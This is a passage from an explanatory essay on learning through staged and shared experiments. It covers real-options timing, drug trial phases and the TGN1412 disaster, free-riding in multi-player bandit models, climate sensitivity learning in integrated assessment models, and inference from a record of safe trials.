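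In his example of input-cost uncertainty, a project is worth $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next period the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Building now earns $0.20. Waiting and building only if the cost falls earns an average of $0.60, ignoring interest.

Pindyck used the model to examine whether an American utility should have started building a nuclear power plant in 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island. A finished plant was worth about $2,000 per kilowatt, and the average expected cost was $1,435. If the only uncertainty had been technical, a utility should have been willing to build at an expected cost of up to about $1,600 to $1,900, so the average plant was worth starting. But regulators were also changing their requirements unpredictably, whether or not a particular utility was building. Even with Pindyck's low estimate of this uncertainty, the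 cutoff fell below $1,300, so it was better to wait.

A firm may also have a third choice. Pindyck mentions that an engineering study can sometimes reduce technical uncertainty before construction begins.

### Drug trials

Drug developers test a new compound on cells and animals, then on people in three phases. BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, and its research partners calculated how many drug programmes moved on from each phase between 2011 and 2020.

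| Stage | Usual participants | What it reveals | Share that moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Tens of people, often healthy | How the body handles the drug and which doses people tolerate | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose | 29% |
| Phase III | Hundreds or thousands of patients | Whether it works better than a placebo or existing treatment, and some less common side effects | 58% |
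| Regulatory review | None | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 91% |

A drug entering phase I had about an 8% chance of approval. The chance rose to 15% for drugs that reached phase II and 52% for those that reached phase III. Drugs were most likely to drop out in phase II, before phase III, which is usually the most expensive phase. Some of the drugs that dropped out may have been good, since companies also abandon programmes for commercial reasons.

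Phase I trials are themselves divided into stages. Researchers give a low dose to a small group, called a cohort, and give a higher dose to the next cohort if the first has no serious problems. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers the first trials of a drug in people. It advises basing the size of each increase on how steeply the effects rise with the dose, and how reliably researchers can detect harm before it becomes serious or irreversible.

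Suppose a drug causes mild nausea above 20 milligrams and organ damage above 60. Researchers who start at 1 milligram and double the dose each time will see nausea at 32 milligrams and can stop there. If they multiply by ten instead, they will go from 10 milligrams, which has no visible effect, to 100, which causes organ damage. Small steps help only if a milder effect gives warning of the serious one.

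### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy young men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at a private research unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. The drug was an antibody that directly activates T cells, a type of white blood cell. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, the doctors who later treated the men, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (2006) that in earlier tests the drug had mainly activated T cells that restrain the immune system, and had caused no detectable toxic or inflammatory effects.

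*TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster* is more critical of those tests. Monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, proteins immune cells use as signals, and the developers had done too few experiments on human cells. They had also used animals to estimate a dose that would cause no harm, and based the first human dose on a fraction of it.

Six of the men received the drug and two received a placebo. The staff gave the infusions ten minutes apart. The first severe headaches began about 50 minutes after infusion, and at that pace the staff would have treated most of the group by then. All six men given the drug then developed fever and falling blood pressure as their bodies released large amounts of cytokines. An outside laboratory analysed their blood samples, so the results came too late to guide the staff as the men got worse.

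After 12 hours, one man was struggling to breathe even with extra oxygen, and doctors moved him to intensive care. The other five followed four hours later. All six had lung and kidney problems, and two needed mechanical ventilation. They all survived, but one developed patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes, and *Living in LALA land* reports that some of the men suffered permanent injuries.

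Suntharalingam and colleagues were struck by how similarly the six men had reacted. If the staff had given the drug to one man and waited a day, they would have learned almost as much about its danger, and the other five would have escaped harm.

Regulators found no contamination in the batch and no errors in how staff had given it. Laboratory tests on blood at first failed to reproduce the reaction, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reported. Researchers later reproduced it in human white blood cells by immobilising the antibody before exposing the cells to it, a method described in *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*. A laboratory test could therefore have revealed the danger without anyone being given the drug, but the developers had not known how to design it.

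The monkeys had given so little warning because some of their T cells differ from human ones. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, nobody knew of this difference in 2006. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that scientists took six years to work out why the earlier tests had failed.

### How the rules changed

An expert group appointed by the British government and led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations. One, reported in Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, was that researchers running similar trials should treat one person first and wait long enough for adverse reactions to appear. The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007 and revised it ten years later, after a trial in France. VBB's *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and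 Mitigation* (2017) reports that one healthy volunteer in the French trial died and five were seriously injured.

Under the current guideline, developers should find a dose that seems harmless in animals and estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, using human tissue where possible. The first dose for healthy volunteers should normally be below the one expected to produce the drug's intended effect, with an extra safety margin if the drug is of a new type or has long-lasting effects.

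One person in each cohort normally receives the drug before the others, and the researchers review that person's results before they continue. They also review the whole cohort before raising the dose. In a trial on healthy volunteers, they must stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same cohort have severe reactions, even if these don't meet the official definition of "serious". A reaction may appear a week after a dose, when the researchers may already have approved the next one, so each review also covers new information about earlier cohorts.

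### When an early stage is worth having

Staging protects people only if an early stage is both informative about the later ones and less dangerous than they are. The animal tests of TGN1412 put no people at risk, but they revealed little about how people would react. The danger became clear only with the first human infusions, which exposed six men to it almost at the same time.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the test can't detect the danger that remains. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a drug is dangerous to humans. She is 80% sure that monkeys react to it as humans do, in which case a monkey study would certainly reveal the danger. A clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. Repeating the study on a thousand more monkeys wouldn't lower it further, because monkeys can't reveal any danger that remains. A test on human cells might. The European Medicines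 Agency requires developers to justify their choice of animal, and discourages studies of biological drugs in irrelevant species because the results can mislead.

An informative stage may still be too dangerous. Suppose that 10% of the projects in the opening example cause an accident costing 100 as soon as the firm tries them. The expected value of the staged project then falls from 5.4 to −4.6, because the firm discovers the danger only by causing the accident. If the first stage were small enough to limit the damage to 10, the project would still be worth 4.4.

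But a smaller stage may reveal less. A dose too low to harm anyone may have no measurable effect, and under the European guideline, a starting dose far below the expected effective dose may not be appropriate for some patients.

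## Experiments that others can watch

People often learn from experiments they did not run. Fishing crews see where other boats catch fish, and oil companies watch their rivals drill. After six volunteers suffered in the TGN1412 trial, every company working on similar antibodies knew of the danger.

Information from an experiment that others can watch is what economists call a public good. Any number of people can use it, and whoever ran the experiment cannot keep the others from learning it. Each person would therefore like to free-ride by letting somebody else run the experiment.

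### Ten laboratories and one line of research

Suppose the chemist from the section on bandit problems is one of ten, each with her own laboratory. They can each earn $1 million a year from contract work or pursue the same line of research, which is either good for all ten or bad for all ten. Each sees what the others do and find, so one discovery shows them all that the line is good.

At a belief of 10%, a laboratory that does research gives up $800,000 a year in expected income for a 2% chance a year of a discovery worth $10 million to it. The expected gain is only $200,000 a year, so it prefers contract work. But the discovery would also be worth $10 million to each of the other nine laboratories. The expected gain to all ten is $2 million a year, so they would continue the research if they cared about their joint income.

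If N laboratories cooperate, they should stop when the cost of one laboratory's research equals the gain to all of them:

s − gp* = N × p*(g − s)/μ

This gives the formula that Cripps and colleagues derive for a cooperating group:

p* = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

With the chemist's numbers, the cutoff is 0.5/(N + 1). It is 25% for one laboratory and about 4.5% for ten.

When each laboratory pursues its own interest, the outcome depends on what each expects the others to do. Cripps and colleagues look for equilibria, in which no laboratory could do better by changing only its own plan. They assume that each laboratory can divide its effort between research and contract work, and that its plan depends only on the belief all the laboratories share. In the one equilibrium where all the laboratories behave alike, research dwindles to nothing as the belief approaches 25%, the point at which a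 chemist working alone would stop.

The table assumes that everyone starts with a belief of 50%.

| | One laboratory alone | Ten, each for itself | Ten cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at which research ends | 25% | 25% | 4.5% |
| Total research without a discovery, in laboratory-years | 5.5 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Chance of dropping a good line | 33% | 33% | 5% |
| Average yearly income per laboratory | $1.19 million | $1.23 million | $1.41 million |

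Adding nine more laboratories does not increase the total amount of research and can even slow it down. At a belief of 40%, each of the ten spends only about 5% of its effort on research, so together they do half as much as one chemist would alone. If no discovery comes, it takes more than five years for their belief to fall from 50% to 35%, compared with about three years for the chemist alone.

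### The encouragement effect

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, were the first to study a bandit problem with several players. They found that what they called the encouragement effect works against free-riding. A player may experiment more now because her results could lead others to experiment later, and she would learn from their results too.

In their model, the risky arm pays a noisy income, so the players' hopes rise and fall slightly all the time. Suppose a player's belief is slightly below the point at which she would stop if alone. If she continues and has a good run, the others may become hopeful enough to start again. One good run doesn't settle the question, so she can use the information they then produce.

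In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019) give an example with five players whose results come partly as noisy income and partly as occasional windfalls. One player alone would stop experimenting at a belief of 45%, and a cooperating group would stop at 27%. In the equilibrium where all five behave alike, they stop at 40%. Encouragement therefore lowers the cutoff by only about a quarter as much as cooperation would.

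The chemists don't encourage one another at all, because one of them can revive the others' interest only by making a discovery. The discovery would also tell her everything she wanted to know, so she would have nothing left to learn from the research that followed.

### Why they cannot all use a simple cutoff

Cripps and colleagues prove that their model has no equilibrium in which all the players use the kind of simple cutoff that a chemist working alone uses.

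Over a middle range of beliefs, each of two laboratories wants to do research if the other waits, and to wait if the other does research. They therefore cannot both stop at the same belief. If both used simple cutoffs, one would have to do all the research in that range while the other waited for its results.

The free-rider waits and gets the same information without paying for it, so it expects a higher income. In this model, that also makes it keener on research. It can expect more than its contract income only because of what research may reveal, so the more it expects, the more further results are worth to it. At some beliefs, therefore, the free-rider would want to do research whatever the other did, while the other would rather wait. This means the roles must switch at least once.

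In the most unequal equilibrium for two laboratories with the chemist's numbers, both do research until their belief falls to about 44%. One then continues alone until it falls to 41%, and the other does all the remaining research, down to 25%.

The laboratories stop at 25% because one of them has to be the last to do research. That laboratory knows that nobody will take over from it, so it stops where it would if it were alone. Cripps and colleagues found that laboratories can avoid this by taking shorter and shorter turns, so that none ever has a last turn. The total amount of research can then come close to the best amount, but it is done too slowly because only one laboratory works at a time. Hörner and colleagues regard these equilibria as a quirk of continuous time, with no equivalent when laboratories can change their actions only at fixed intervals.

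### Threats and secrets

Free-riding is harder to sustain if the other players can respond to it. In Hörner and colleagues' model, players can base their choices on past behaviour as well as the current belief. They might all agree to keep experimenting, knowing that if anyone quits early, the others will stop too. A player who considers quitting then has to weigh what she gives up by experimenting against the information from everyone's experiments, as a cooperating group would.

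If results arrive as noisy income, such threats can bring the group as close as one likes to the best outcome, provided players can revise their choices often enough. But they help the chemists much less. If a discovery comes just before the cutoff, everyone knows the line is good, and nobody has information to withhold. If no discovery comes, they are all about to stop anyway. At best, threats make all ten work at full speed until their belief reaches 25%, which takes less than seven months. Average income rises to $1.32 million, but the chemists still drop a third of good lines.

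Keeping results private may encourage more experimentation. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs*, confirm that when results are public and one success settles the matter, players stop at the single player's cutoff even if a mediator helps them coordinate. They also find that the socially best amount of experimentation can be an equilibrium when results are private and players can only send each other simple messages. This requires that players start out optimistic enough and that the chance of success in each trial is not too high.

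Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, also remove the messages. Two players take turns, and each sees the other's choice but not the resulting payoff. If one keeps taking the risk, the other cannot tell whether she has succeeded or is still trying. He therefore stays more hopeful than if he had seen her fail, and experiments for longer.

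Renault and colleagues prove that players who see each other's choices but not the results always experiment at least as much as they would if the results were public. In equilibria where players draw plausible conclusions from each other's choices and do not randomize, the number of failed experiments before they give up is at most two below the best number, and can be up to twice the best number. Such equilibria do not always exist, but where they do, hiding the results can turn too little experimentation into too much.

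### Tests with paid volunteers

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the theory on 100 people in Sydney, in groups of two or three. Each person played six games lasting two minutes on average, and could switch at any time between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option had a 50% chance of being good, in which case it paid a large sum every 100 seconds on average. In some groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or good for no one. In the others, each member's risky option was good or bad independently, so players could learn nothing from one another.

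A person acting alone should have stopped taking the risk when their belief fell to about 23%. In the equilibria that Cripps and colleagues describe, some players free-ride at beliefs just above that. In the best equilibrium with threats, everyone keeps taking the risk until the belief falls to 23%, so the two kinds of group should have behaved alike.

| | Same quality for all (pairs / trios) | Independent quality (pairs / trios) |
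|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the risky option, where theory allows free-riding | 51% / 51% | 78% / 78% |
| Games in which a player followed a simple cutoff | 29% / 33% | 83% / 79% |
| Time before a first success with exactly one player taking the risk | 63% / 50% | 20% / 8% |

People who could learn from one another took fewer risks, switched more often and frequently left one player to experiment alone. They also earned more, by about 20% in pairs and 45% in trios, though the difference for pairs could plausibly be due to chance. Hoelzemann and Klein found no sign of encouragement, and the theory predicts none in this game.

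This behaviour looks more like taking turns than like the best equilibrium. But some of the caution had no strategic reason, because players who shared a risky option used it less than players with nothing to learn from others even when it seemed very likely to be good, and they should have chosen it whatever the others did. Among pairs, but not trios, this gap widened significantly at the beliefs where free-riding made sense. In games that lasted past the point where players should have given up the risky option, those with nothing to learn from others still spent 66% to 76% of their remaining time on it.

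In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) had 52 students play 20 rounds of a simpler game in pairs. Each round had two periods. In each period, a player could take a fixed payment or draw three balls from an urn, earning $5 for every red one. Neither player knew how many balls were red, but both saw the results of any draws before the second period.

The best choice for players with a fixed payment of $8 depended on their partner's payment. The draws were worth $7.50 on average if every mix of colours was equally likely, so an $8 player who drew gave up an average of 50 cents to gain information. If her partner's fixed payment was only $4, he had good reason to draw anyway, so she should have left the drawing to him. If his was $12, he had good reason not to draw, so she should have drawn herself.

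The $4 players drew in the first period 95% of the time, and the $12 players 2% of the time. The $8 players drew 22% of the time with a $4 partner and 47% of the time with a $12 partner, compared with theoretical predictions of 0% and 100%. They considered whether their partner would experiment for them, but seemed to undervalue the information when they had to produce it themselves. Their mistakes cost them little. Another possible explanation, according to Hoelzemann and Klein, is that the students were not told the odds and may have disliked betting on unknown ones.

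### Races for a prize

The chemists do too little research because a discovery by one of them benefits the rest. If the first to succeed takes the whole prize, a discovery hurts the others, and there can be too much research.

Suppose two firms can each spend 30 on a project with a 50% chance of success. A success is worth 100 to society, and the winner receives all of it. If both succeed, a coin toss decides who wins. With one firm, society gains 50 − 30 = 20 on average. With two, the chance of at least one success rises to 75%, but the average gain falls to 75 − 60 = 15. The second firm joins anyway, because its 37.5% chance of winning is worth 37.5 and it spends only 30. Part of that 37.5 would otherwise have gone to its rival.

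The result depends on how much of the value the winner can keep. If imitators leave the winner with less than 60, neither firm tries. If the winner keeps between 60 and 80, one firm tries, which is best for society. Above 80, both try.

The waste also depends on the second firm having to commit before it knows the first firm's result. If the firms moved one after the other and results came immediately, the second would spend its 30 only if the first had failed.

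In *Racing with a rearview mirror*, Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) study what happens when results take time. Investors in a long line each get one chance to put money into a project that may be impossible. They know about every past failure, but not about investments whose results are still to come. The first investor to succeed wins the whole prize and ends the race.

If results arrive immediately, the investors do exactly what a single funding agency would want. They invest as much as they can until their belief falls to a cutoff, then stop for good. If results are delayed, an investor also has to consider that someone ahead of her may already have won without knowing it.

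In one of their examples, investors start with a 40% belief that the project is possible, and the cutoff is 29%. If the delay is a year, they invest fully for almost six months. Then they stop because too many earlier attempts are still pending, even though no bad news has arrived. When the first failures come in at the end of the year, investors are less hopeful but also face less competition, and they start again at 40% of the earlier rate. Each later wave is smaller than the last. With a starting belief of 90%, investment falls over time but never stops.

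Klein and colleagues illustrate this with the search for planets around other stars. When Didier Queloz began his doctorate with Michel Mayor in 1992, a decade of failed searches had lowered hopes but also discouraged many rivals. The two found a planet in 1995 and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

Investors spend too much early, because an investor with only one chance can't hold money back until some results are in, as the funding agency can. The delay doesn't make them spend too much in total, though. If every attempt fails, they eventually spend as much as the agency would, because the winner's prize equals the full value of the discovery.

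### When bystanders bear the harm

Experiments can also harm people who have no part in them. Suppose that research on a bad line causes pollution that costs the neighbours h million dollars a year for each laboratory, and that nobody notices until much later, so the chemists learn nothing from it. If they ignore the neighbours, they still stop at 25%. Counting the harm, they should stop when

(s − gp) + h(1 − p) = N × p(g − s)/μ

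The table shows the belief at which research should stop.

| Yearly harm from each laboratory, if the line is bad | One laboratory | Ten laboratories sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 4.5% |
| $1 million | 40% | 8.7% |
| $6 million | 70% | 25% |
| $20 million | 88% | 50% |

The chemists do too little research when the right cutoff is below 25% and too much when it is above. With ten laboratories, the benefit to the other laboratories and the harm to the neighbours cancel out at $6 million a year. At that level, a subsidy to stop free-riding would make matters worse unless the chemists also had to pay for the pollution. Hörner and colleagues similarly point out that firms competing in both research and product sales have a reason to free-ride only if, on balance, one firm's research benefits the others.

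When a single laboratory's results help nobody else, no benefit to others offsets the harm its experiments do to its neighbours. If the laboratory ignores that harm, it continues experimenting for too long, even if the harm is small.

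## Learning how strongly the climate responds

Greenhouse gas emissions, like the laboratories' pollution, harm people who had no part in causing them. The emissions also produce information. Nobody knows exactly how much the planet will warm as carbon dioxide builds up in the air, and one way to find out is to measure the temperature as people emit more.

The main unknown is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average global temperature if carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level and stays there. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C in its sixth assessment. "Likely" here means a subjective probability of 66% (Jensen and Traeger 2022, *Pricing an Unknown Climate*). The range is wide in economic terms because damage rises faster than temperature. Using a common damage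 formula, Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, calculate that warming of 4.5°C would cost seven times as much output as 1.5°C.

Economists study what to do about this with integrated assessment models, which join a simple climate model to a model of the world economy. An imaginary planner chooses emissions year by year, weighing the production they allow against the damage they will cause. The solution gives the best emissions path and the carbon tax that would produce it. Many of these models are versions of DICE, which William Nordhaus built.

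### What a year's temperature reveals

Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, gave the planner in such a model something to learn. One equation is enough to show how she does it:

T(t) = f·T(t − 1) + b·x(t) + noise

Here T is the warming since pre-industrial times, and f is the fraction of one year's warming that persists into the next. The variable x is the number of doublings of greenhouse gases since pre-industrial times, so the 2005 concentration, 36% above the pre-industrial level, counts as 0.44. Each doubling adds b to the warming every year, and the noise is the year's weather. If x stays at 1, the warming settles at b/(1 − f), which is the climate sensitivity.

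Kelly and Kolstad treated b as the unknown. Each year the planner subtracts the warming left over from the year before and divides the rest by x. This gives her a new estimate of b, blurred by the weather. If the weather noise has a variance of σ², Bayes' rule combines this estimate with her earlier belief as follows:

1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + x²/σ²

The last term is the information from one year's reading. Doubling x quadruples this information, just as the technician learned more from a larger turn of the dial. Emissions are an experiment in this sense, because they raise x and make the warming easier to tell from the weather.

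Suppose that b is about 1 and that the weather noise has a standard deviation of 0.11°C. With x at 0.44, each year adds 16 to the right-hand side. To estimate b to within 5% with 95% confidence, the planner needs a total of about 1,600, which takes 100 years. If x were 0.88, she would need 25 years. *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) reports that Kelly and Kolstad's planner took about 90 years. Kelly and Kolstad proved that a stricter climate policy slows learning, because it weakens the signal.

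Their planner already knew f. In 2007 Leach made both f and b unknown, and found that learning might then take thousands of years. A warmer year than expected may mean that greenhouse gases have a stronger effect than the planner thought (a higher b), or that earlier warming lasts longer (a higher f). Suppose last year's warming was 0.8°C and x is 0.5. She should expect 1.08°C this year whether f is 0.6 and b is 1.2, or f is 0.8 and b is 0.88. But the sensitivity is 3°C in the first case and 4.4°C in the second. She can tell them apart only as past warming changes relative to greenhouse gases, and random variation in the weather makes the difference harder to detect.

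### Ruling out the worst cases

Kelly and Tan returned to a single unknown, but chose f, which represents climate feedbacks, the changes caused by warming that then increase or reduce it. For example, melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. They set b at about 0.97 and started the planner in 2005 with an estimate for f of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13.

| Value of f | Distance from the estimate | Climate sensitivity |
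|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Two standard deviations below | 1.6°C |
| 0.52 | One below | 2.0°C |
| 0.65 | None | 2.8°C |
| 0.78 | One above | 4.4°C |
| 0.91 | Two above | 10.7°C |

Her doubt about f is symmetrical, but her doubt about the sensitivity has a long upper tail. Economists call such a tail fat if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. A planner with these beliefs worries mostly about the tail, because the worst damage lies there.

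Kelly and Tan found that the planner could rule out most of the upper tail long before she knew the sensitivity precisely. A sensitivity of 4.26°C corresponds to an f of 0.77, which, after one degree of warming, predicts a temperature next year 0.12°C higher than the estimate of 0.65 does. That difference is about the size of ordinary weather noise, so a few years of readings provide strong evidence against the higher value if it is wrong. If the true sensitivity was 2.76°C, the planner's probability for 4.26°C or more fell from 16.5% to 1.3% in five years and to 0.02% in ten.

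On average over everything she thought possible in 2005, she needed about nine years to become 99% confident that the sensitivity was no more than 1.5°C above her current estimate. Adding a simple ocean to the model raised this to 16 years. Finding the sensitivity to within 5% took about 80 years. She learned more slowly if the true sensitivity was high, because high sensitivities are much harder to tell apart. Sensitivities of 5°C and 6.5°C, for example, correspond to values of f that differ by only 0.04 (0.81 and 0.85).

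Real scientists have not learned this fast. If the true sensitivity was 2.76°C, Kelly and Tan's planner would have had a 95% interval of 2.4 to 3.3°C by 2015. The IPCC's range, published six years later, is wider even though its confidence level is only 66%. Kelly and Tan acknowledge that several unknowns at once would slow learning, though they could not say by how much. Evidence also arrives slowly because the ocean has enormous thermal inertia and high sensitivity involves long timescales, according to Stand-Up Economist, a site that carries the abstract of a paper co-written by the climate scientist Gerard Roe. A planet that will eventually warm a great deal may therefore be hard to distinguish for decades from one that will warm less.

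### How much learning changes the best policy

In many early studies of uncertainty about climate sensitivity, economists ran a model several times with different values for it and averaged the resulting policies. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, object that the planner in each run knows the true sensitivity, so the average doesn't show what an uncertain planner should do. In newer models, the planner doesn't know the sensitivity and takes into account what she may learn about it.

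Passive learning, the information she expects to receive whatever she emits, gives her reasons both to emit more now and to emit less. She can allow higher emissions now if she will be able to cut them quickly after bad news. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so she may prefer to keep emissions low until she knows more. Lemoine and Rudik add that a hot year both causes damage and raises her estimate of the climate's sensitivity, which makes the future look riskier and strengthens the case for caution.

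The table compares the planner's first choice with what she would do if she were certain that the sensitivity equalled her best estimate.

| Model | Little or no learning expected | Learning expected |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Tan, emissions in 2005 | 38% lower | 19% lower |
| Jensen and Traeger, carbon tax in 2014 | 24% higher | 21% higher |
| Lemoine and Rudik, carbon tax in 2005 | 1% higher | 9% higher |

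In Kelly and Tan's model, expecting to learn halves the extra emissions cut that the planner makes as a precaution against a high sensitivity, because she knows she will soon rule it out or discover it. If the sensitivity turns out to be 5°C, she brings emissions to about the right level within 17 years and then keeps them slightly lower for decades to make up for the earlier excess. The model contains no irreversible changes or tipping points, which could prevent this correction. Hwang, Reynès and Tol, in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, also find that a planner who can learn cuts emissions less than one who cannot, and that this difference grows with the size of the tail.

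Jensen and Traeger found that the speed of learning has almost no effect on the carbon tax. Their tax is $10.90 a ton under certainty. When the planner is uncertain and learns from temperatures, it is $13.20 if temperatures are fairly steady and $13.50 if they are noisier, which slows learning. They conclude that the prospect of better information does not justify a wait-and-see policy. In Lemoine and Rudik's model, the tax is $7.80 a ton under certainty, $7.87 with uncertainty and no learning, and $8.52 with learning. Lemoine and Rudik could not say why the published results differ so much, because the models vary in too many ways at once.

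A planner may value information highly even if expecting it hardly changes what she does today, because she will use it later. *Optimal Climate Policy When Damages are Unknown* (2020) estimates the benefit of learning how much harm warming does at $750 billion. A planner loses some of this kind of benefit if she commits to a policy in advance. Lemoine and Rudik report that Fitzpatrick and Kelly (2017) found that uncertainty makes a fixed limit on warming more expensive compared with a policy that responds to new information.

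*Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity* (Romero-Wilcock and Wieners, 2026) examines the same choice in a model with many interacting agents instead of a single planner. It compares policymakers who adjust to new estimates of the sensitivity with those who do not, and policies designed for the expected sensitivity with policies designed for its 99th percentile.

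### Emitting more in order to learn

If higher emissions make the signal clearer, emitting more could help the world learn sooner how dangerous emissions are. This is the argument for active learning, but economists disagree even about whether active learning favours higher or lower emissions. Leach suggested that a planner might cut emissions less to learn faster. Jensen and Traeger agree that active learning favours higher emissions, but find the effect negligible.

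Lemoine and Rudik split the effect of active learning on the best carbon tax into two parts. Extra emissions let the planner learn the climate's sensitivity sooner, which lowers the tax. But they also widen the range of possible outcomes, because the planet would be hotter when she discovered a high sensitivity, and this raises the tax. In their calculation the second effect is larger, so active learning raises the tax slightly. They caution that they could not completely separate the effect of active learning from the other effects of uncertainty.

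The effect is small because one year's emissions add little to the carbon already in the air. An extra 8 billion tonnes of carbon in a single year would roughly double emissions in these models. In Kelly and Tan's model, it would raise the amount of carbon in the air by about 1% and the next year's temperature by about 0.014°C, an eighth of the ordinary weather noise. Half of the extra carbon would still be in the air 83 years later.

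A lasting change in policy makes little difference to learning either. When Kelly and Tan gave the planner more concern for the future, her initial emissions were about 40% lower. After ten years, her 95% interval for the sensitivity was 0.94°C wide, compared with 0.91°C under the higher emissions.

In Lemoine and Rudik's model, the best tax on carbon dioxide is about $8.50 per ton, which equals the expected damage from emitting one more ton. The information gained from emitting that ton is no reason to lower the tax. If warming does more harm than the model assumes, the case for emitting more to learn is even weaker.

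The chemist received no more evidence once she gave up her research, but the world would keep learning if it stopped emitting, because the carbon already in the air would continue to warm the planet. In Kelly and Tan's model, ten years without emissions would reduce x only from 0.44 to 0.41, so the temperature record would remain nearly as informative as before.

Some deliberate experiments on the climate would slow learning. In *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021) model a plan to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. A small release cancels part of the warming, which makes the remainder harder to distinguish from weather. The planner is also unsure how well the particles work, so she has to separate their effect from that of the climate sensitivity. To learn faster about the particles, she would have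 to release about 37 million tonnes of sulphur, nearly twice as much as the eruption of Mount Pinatubo did. To learn faster about the climate sensitivity, she would have to release many times more.

In Kelly and colleagues' model, a small planet-wide release is still worthwhile because the cooling outweighs the lost information. They did not consider laboratory or local experiments, which might teach researchers something without changing the global temperature.

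### Evidence that needs no extra emissions

The information from a year's reading is x²/σ², so reducing the noise helps as much as strengthening the signal. If scientists could explain half of the variance in yearly temperatures, each reading would be as informative as if x had risen by 41%. Satellites measure the energy that enters and leaves the planet, and ocean instruments record how much heat has gone into the sea. These measurements make it easier to separate natural swings from the trend. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that investing in more accurate climate observations could reduce uncertainty faster than passive learning.

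Past climates provide evidence from changes that have already happened. During the last ice age the planet was colder and the air held less carbon dioxide, so scientists can use traces from that time to estimate how strongly temperature responds. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, describes how Annan and Hargreaves combined such evidence with twentieth-century observations. Their estimate of the sensitivity was much narrower and made very high values look less likely.

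The upper tail of climate sensitivity is still the hardest part to rule out. Roe and Marcia Baker argued in 2007 that this tail follows from the nature of the climate system (abstract reproduced in Global Dashboard's *Climate sensitivity*, 2007). As the table of feedback values shows, when f is close to 1, even a small uncertainty in f leaves a wide range of possible sensitivities.

Scientists have nevertheless narrowed the estimated range for climate sensitivity. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and no best estimate. *New study 'reduces uncertainty' for climate sensitivity* (Dunne, 2018) described a study that estimated 2.8°C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The IPCC's current range, 2.5 to 4°C, is half as wide as its 2013 range. The evidence comes from past climates, temperature records and a better understanding of the physical processes. Of these, only the temperature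 records become clearer when people emit more.

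## What a record without catastrophe says about the next step

Climate scientists can estimate the effects of a larger amount of warming from a smaller one because they have a physical model that connects the two. People who argue from a safe record often have no such model. They infer that because earlier risky steps ended well, the next one probably will too. Whether they are right depends on how similar the next step is to the earlier ones.

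### Twenty identical trials

Suppose a company has started the same type of furnace 20 times without an explosion. If the chance of an explosion is p each time, the chance of 20 safe starts is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5% when p is 13.9%. If p were any higher, 20 safe starts would have had less than a 5% chance, so statisticians call 13.9% the upper bound at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n safe trials, which gives 15% here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

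The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that gives an estimate instead of a bound. If every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the chance of an explosion at the next start is 1/(n + 2), which here is 1 in 22, or 4.5%.

The estimate depends heavily on that starting belief. Suppose an engineer is initially 50% sure that the furnace cannot explode at all, and otherwise agrees with Laplace. After 20 safe starts, she is about 95% sure that it cannot explode, and she puts the risk of an explosion on the next start at 1 in 484.

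All these calculations assume that p stays the same, that the starts are independent and that the company notices every explosion. They also assume that any harm appears promptly, which would be false if a past start had already set off a disaster that nobody could see yet.

### When each step goes further than the last

Suppose instead that someone is stacking weights on a shelf and thinks its breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 kilograms. The shelf holds 60, so she can rule out every value up to 60 and spread her belief evenly over the range from 60 to 100. Statisticians call this truncating the belief. The next 10 kilograms cover a quarter of that range, so they have a 25% chance of breaking the shelf.

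When she put on the first 10 kilograms, the risk was only 10%. If the shelf has held x kilograms, the risk of adding 10 more is 10/(100 − x), which rises with every success and reaches 100% for the last 10 kilograms. If the shelf doesn't weaken with use, putting the same 60 kilograms on it another 20 times would teach her nothing about whether it can hold 70.

The risk rises because she is sure the shelf will break by 100 kilograms. Other beliefs about the threshold, the level at which disaster strikes, give different results. In the table, all three beliefs put the risk of the first step at 10%. Under the constant-risk belief, each further 10 units is as risky as the last. Under the falling-risk belief, the chance of crossing the threshold in the next 10 units is 10/(100 + x), because each success suggests the threshold may be very far away.

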